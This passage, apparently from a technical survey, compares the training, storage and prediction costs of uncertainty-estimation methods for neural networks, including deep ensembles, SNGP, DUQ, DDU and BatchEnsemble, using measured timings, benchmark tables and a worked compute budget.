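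Forcing ensemble members to disagree on the training images can make them fit those images badly, so Steger and colleagues force disagreement on unlabelled images from another source or on training images cut into patches and shuffled. The method relies on these images resembling the unfamiliar inputs that matter, much as a distance-aware network relies on a suitable measure of distance.

To save computation, all the members share one feature extractor and differ only in their output layers. This brings back the problem of feature collapse. If the extractor gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a training example, the output layers can disagree about the unfamiliar input only if they also disagree about the training example. Steger and colleagues therefore recommend retraining only the output layers when the pretrained extractor has been regularized against feature collapse.

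## What the methods cost to train, store and run

An ensemble of M networks needs about M times as much storage as one network, and about M times as much computation for training and for each prediction. The members don't depend on each other, so a user with M processors can train or run them all at once in little more time than one network takes, though the total computation stays the same.

A distance-aware network avoids most of the repeated training, storage and computation that a deep ensemble requires. Depending on the method, though, it needs extra calculations during training, large matrices for the output method, or several training runs to find good settings.

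### Measured prediction times

In 2020, Liu and colleagues measured the time per example for SNGP, DUQ and an ensemble of ten networks. They used a Wide ResNet-28-10 for images and BERT for the chatbot requests in CLINC.

| Time per example (ms) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.91 | 5.20 | 10.42 |
| Spectral normalization only | 5.20 | 6.20 | 17.36 |
| GP head only | 5.58 | 6.82 | 18.93 |
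| SNGP | 6.25 | 6.94 | 17.36 |
| DUQ | 8.68 | 6.51 | 15.60 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 27.10 | 46.79 | 85.62 |
| Ensemble of ten | 38.10 | 42.06 | 84.46 |

SNGP took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the ordinary network. The ensemble took 8 to 10 times as long, which suggests that its members ran one after another. An ensemble of five would take about half that time, still 2.4 to 3 times as long as SNGP. The paper lists an eight-core Cloud TPU v2, a Google processor for neural networks, as the training hardware and no other hardware for the timings.

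Differences of a millisecond or two in this table mean little. The ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ only in their number of outputs (10 and 100), yet one took 33% longer. Spectral normalization shouldn't slow down predictions, because a user can store the rescaled weights after training, but the version with only spectral normalization was 1 to 7 ms slower than the ordinary network.

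The GP head's measured overhead also looks too large for the amount of computation it adds. On CIFAR-10, its ten covariance matrices require about 10 million multiplications per image, compared with about 5 billion for the rest of the network. Most of the overhead probably comes from the software, so a careful implementation might run SNGP almost as fast as an ordinary network.

### Extra work during training

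DUQ's gradient penalty adds the most work to each training step. The penalty contains the gradient of the class scores with respect to the input, so training with it requires differentiating twice.

If one forward pass through the network is one unit of work, an ordinary training step takes roughly three units, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. With the penalty, computing the scores and their input gradient takes about two units and differentiating the result takes about four more, so the step takes about six units, twice as many as usual. It also needs more memory to store the intermediate values of both calculations.

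Spectral normalization takes much less computation. In a fully connected layer, one power iteration takes two matrix-vector multiplications. An ordinary training step on 32 examples takes about 96 multiplications of that size, so the iteration adds about 2% to the layer's computation, and less with larger batches.

The length of training can matter more. For images, Liu and colleagues trained SNGP for 250 epochs, 25% more than the usual 200. On CLINC, they got better results with 40 epochs than with the 150 used in the original BERT setup.

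Building the GP head's precision matrix adds about D² multiplications per example, or about a million at D = 1,024. With the exact sum, these are needed only in the last epoch. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of D³ operations, or about a billion, which is fewer than the Wide ResNet needs for a single image.

Fitting DDU's Gaussians takes one more forward pass over the training set, which costs about a third of an epoch.

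### The storage problem of class-wise covariances

At D = 1,024, a covariance matrix shared by all classes in the GP head has about a million entries and takes 4.2 MB in 32-bit numbers. A separate matrix for each of 1,000 classes would take 4.2 GB in total. DUQ's output layer would take about 1 GB for 1,000 classes if the features and centres both had 512 entries.

DDU needs one covariance matrix per class, and the size of each matrix grows with the square of the number of features. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the matrices have 1,000 × 2,048² = 4.2 billion entries and take about 17 GB, compared with 0.1 GB for the network. Even on CIFAR-100, the covariance matrices for the Wide ResNet's 640 features have 41 million entries, more than the network's 36.5 million weights.

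These matrices also slow down prediction. Computing the density under all 1,000 Gaussians takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image, roughly as many as the ResNet-50 itself needs. In 2022, Liu and colleagues called density models on constrained features computationally prohibitive for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet. Other researchers have since published ImageNet results for DDU, so the calculation is feasible on a large machine, but the matrices take up 17 GB, which is far too much for a phone.

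There are several ways to reduce the storage:

| Covariances for 2,048 features and 1,000 classes | Entries | Size in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for each class | 4.2 billion | 16.8 GB |
| Half of each matrix, using its symmetry | 2.1 billion | 8.4 GB |
| Full matrix for each class, features reduced to 256 | 66 million | 262 MB |
| Full matrix for each class, features reduced to 128 | 16 million | 66 MB |
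| One matrix shared by all classes | 4.2 million | 16.8 MB |
| Variances only, for each class | 2.0 million | 8.2 MB |

Each class's matrix is symmetric, so storing only half of it loses no information, but this saves only half the space. Sharing one matrix across all classes saves a great deal of both time and space, but it assumes that every class has the same spread and orientation. The computer multiplies the features by the shared matrix once and compares the result with 1,000 class means, which takes about 6 million multiplications. Storing only the variances ignores all correlations between features.

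Reducing the features to 128, for example by keeping the directions in which they vary most, also makes the covariances easier to estimate. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, which is too few for 2,048 features but gives about ten images per feature when there are 128. However, the method will miss an unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in the discarded directions.

### Tuning and a worked budget

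Finding the lowest spectral bound that preserves accuracy requires a separate training run for each candidate value. These runs can use up the time saved by not training an ensemble.

In a hypothetical example, one ordinary training run of a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes takes 100 processor-hours, and one processor-hour is enough for a million predictions. SNGP trains for 25% more epochs, and its predictions take 1.6 times as long, as in the CIFAR-10 measurements. A user who tunes SNGP tries four spectral bounds and trains one ordinary network to compare the accuracy.

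| Method | Training and tuning (hours) | Storage | 100 million predictions (hours) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 102 MB | 100 | 200 |
| Ordinary network, density with shared covariance | 101 | 127 MB | 100 | 201 |
| SNGP, bound already known | 125 | 111 MB | 160 | 285 |
| SNGP, four bounds tried | 600 | 111 MB | 160 | 760 |
| Ensemble of five | 500 | 511 MB | 500 | 1,000 |

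With tuning, SNGP takes 100 hours more than the ensemble to train, but it saves 3.4 hours per million predictions, so it uses fewer hours overall after about 29 million predictions. If the user trains three seeds for each bound, SNGP's training total rises to 1,600 hours, and it takes about 324 million predictions to make up the difference. For a research project that makes a few thousand predictions, the small ensemble uses fewer hours.

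Shorter trial runs can reduce the training time needed for the search. If each trial takes a quarter of the full training time, the total falls from 600 to 350 hours, including a full final run. However, a bound that seems harmless early in training may still reduce the final accuracy.

The search is also worthwhile if the user retrains often and can keep the same bound. Over twelve monthly retrainings, SNGP would take 600 + 11 × 125 = 1,975 hours, compared with 6,000 for the ensemble. Skipping the search is risky because SNGP with published settings did worse than an ordinary network in the November 2026 benchmark.

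### Adding a score to a trained network

Many users start from a network trained by someone else and lack the resources to retrain it. The simplest option is to fit a density to the network's existing features. Gillis and Spadon compared this approach with other scores in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), using one fixed ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their near-OOD images came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and their far-OOD images from MNIST, SVHN and Textures. The storage figures below follow from the formulas in their paper.

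| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Extra numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.859 | 0.909 | none |
| Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | 0.820 | 0.920 | 267,000 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.887 | 0.934 | 25.6 million |
| Disagreement of 32 output layers | 0.858 | 0.912 | roughly 160,000 |

Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than softmax confidence on far-OOD images and clearly worse on near-OOD ones. The nearest-neighbour score was best on both, but it requires storing the features of every training image, which would take about 10 GB for ImageNet and a ResNet-50.

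None of these scores can recover information that the feature extractor has discarded. To see what constraining it would add, Gillis and Spadon retrained a small convolutional network with spectral normalization and a residual connection. Far-OOD AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.737 for disagreement among output layers, but fell from 0.305 to 0.202 for a score that measures how far features extend in directions that the training data hardly use.

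### Reading an earlier layer

Probabilistic skip connections, which Jimenez and Katzfuss introduced in January 2025, use features from an earlier layer whose outputs still vary within each class but already separate the classes well. Earlier layers usually have far more outputs than the last one. In a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, the chosen layer had 131,072 outputs, so their full covariance matrix would have 17 billion entries and take up 69 GB.

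The method therefore compresses the layer before fitting anything to it:

1. Compute a separate covariance for each channel of the layer, ignoring correlations between channels.
2. Use a Tucker decomposition, which extends principal component analysis to tables with more than two dimensions, to find a small number of combinations of channels and positions.
3. Project the layer's output onto these combinations.
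4. Fit one Gaussian per class to detect unfamiliar inputs, and a linear classifier with a Laplace approximation to make predictions.

Estimating the covariances takes two passes through the training data, though a subset gave similar results. The user also has to choose how many dimensions to keep, but testing a value doesn't require retraining the network. Both the Gaussians and the new classifier use the earlier layer, so the later layers don't need to run. Prediction could therefore take less computation than with the original network.

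An ordinary ResNet-18 already separated Dirty-MNIST from Fashion-MNIST with an AUROC of 0.99, and neither spectral normalization nor the skip connection changed that. For VGG-16, the skip connection raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00, but slightly lowered the score for separating ambiguous digits from clear ones, from 0.98 to 0.95. The results are promising for a network without residual connections, but telling clothes from digits is an easy test.

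On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-28-10, the skip connection lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.023 to 0.005, while retraining with spectral normalization only lowered it to 0.022. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. The comparison does not include temperature scaling, so the gain may come from fitting a new classifier rather than from reading an earlier layer.

The method works only if the network has a layer whose features are good enough for classification and still contain the information needed for detection. Otherwise, the user has to accept lower accuracy, accept weaker detection or retrain the network.

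### A constrained head for vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Training one takes a lot of computation, so a method that replaces only the output layer is attractive. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues, 2026) describes such a replacement, called a head, for a pretrained transformer. The head has two layers of random weights, each weight with a learned mean and standard deviation. Spectral normalization divides the means and standard deviations by the same factor, which limits how much the head can stretch distances.

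The design does not constrain the transformer. It assumes that pretraining has already prevented feature collapse, so it guarantees no lower limit on feature distances. Schäfer and colleagues argue that the head's variance still tracks distance from the training data, but the formula for a simple case suggests otherwise. In one linear layer whose weights are independent and all have variance s², the variance of a logit is s²‖z‖² for features z. Two feature vectors of the same length therefore give the same logit variance, even if one lies among the training examples and the other is far from them. Learned variances can make the head more sensitive in some directions, but the formula still has no term for distance to the data.

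The tests use four small datasets of medical scans, tissue samples and industrial surfaces, and cover label errors and corrupted images rather than OOD detection. With 15% of the training labels swapped between similar images, accuracy was 91.2% with the constrained head, 90.7% with the same head unconstrained and 90.5% with a standard transformer. These differences are well within the 2 to 3 percentage points of variation across runs and datasets. The constraint did make the uncertainty estimates more consistent when the test images were corrupted.

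A score based on distance to the ten nearest neighbours in the features of an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the head's uncertainty. Combining the two gave 0.94.

Each prediction uses 50 random draws of the head's weights, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra computation is significant. Since the transformer's weights are fixed, a user can run it once per image and rerun only the two-layer head for each draw.

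### Cheaper ensembles

Another way to save is to let ensemble members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble stores one weight matrix W per layer and gives each member i two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need 1,048,576 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need only 266,240. The saving is mostly in storage. The members can run together as one batch, but each still needs its own multiplications.

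In January 2026, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues asked in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* whether BatchEnsemble's members behave like an ensemble. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five seeds. The corrupted images use the highest severity level. The last row shows disagreement between members as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information when all members have equal weight.

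| Measure | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 94.1% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| ECE, clean | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 55.8% | 54.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| ECE, corrupted | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| AUROC against SVHN | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.924 |
| Disagreement on SVHN | not applicable | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.277 |

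BatchEnsemble performed almost exactly like a single network, and its members hardly disagreed even on unfamiliar images. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the four members had nearly identical weights and almost always made the same predictions. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations that separate networks can. Many schemes that share weights have this limitation, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

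The result may not hold for larger networks. The BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with wider networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs, whereas these networks trained for only 75.

Sharing the whole feature extractor saves computation as well as storage. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) found that repulsive last-layer ensembles, whose output layers are trained to make different predictions, had faster inference than both Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

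Output layers on shared features tend to learn nearly the same function, so Gillis and Spadon penalize correlations between the layers. The extra disagreement improved calibration on a small convolutional network, where ten such layers had an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.119 for a single network and 0.035 for ten separate networks. It did not improve the detection of unfamiliar images. The layers' far-OOD AUROC was 0.605, below both the separate networks (0.672) and the single network's softmax confidence (0.723).
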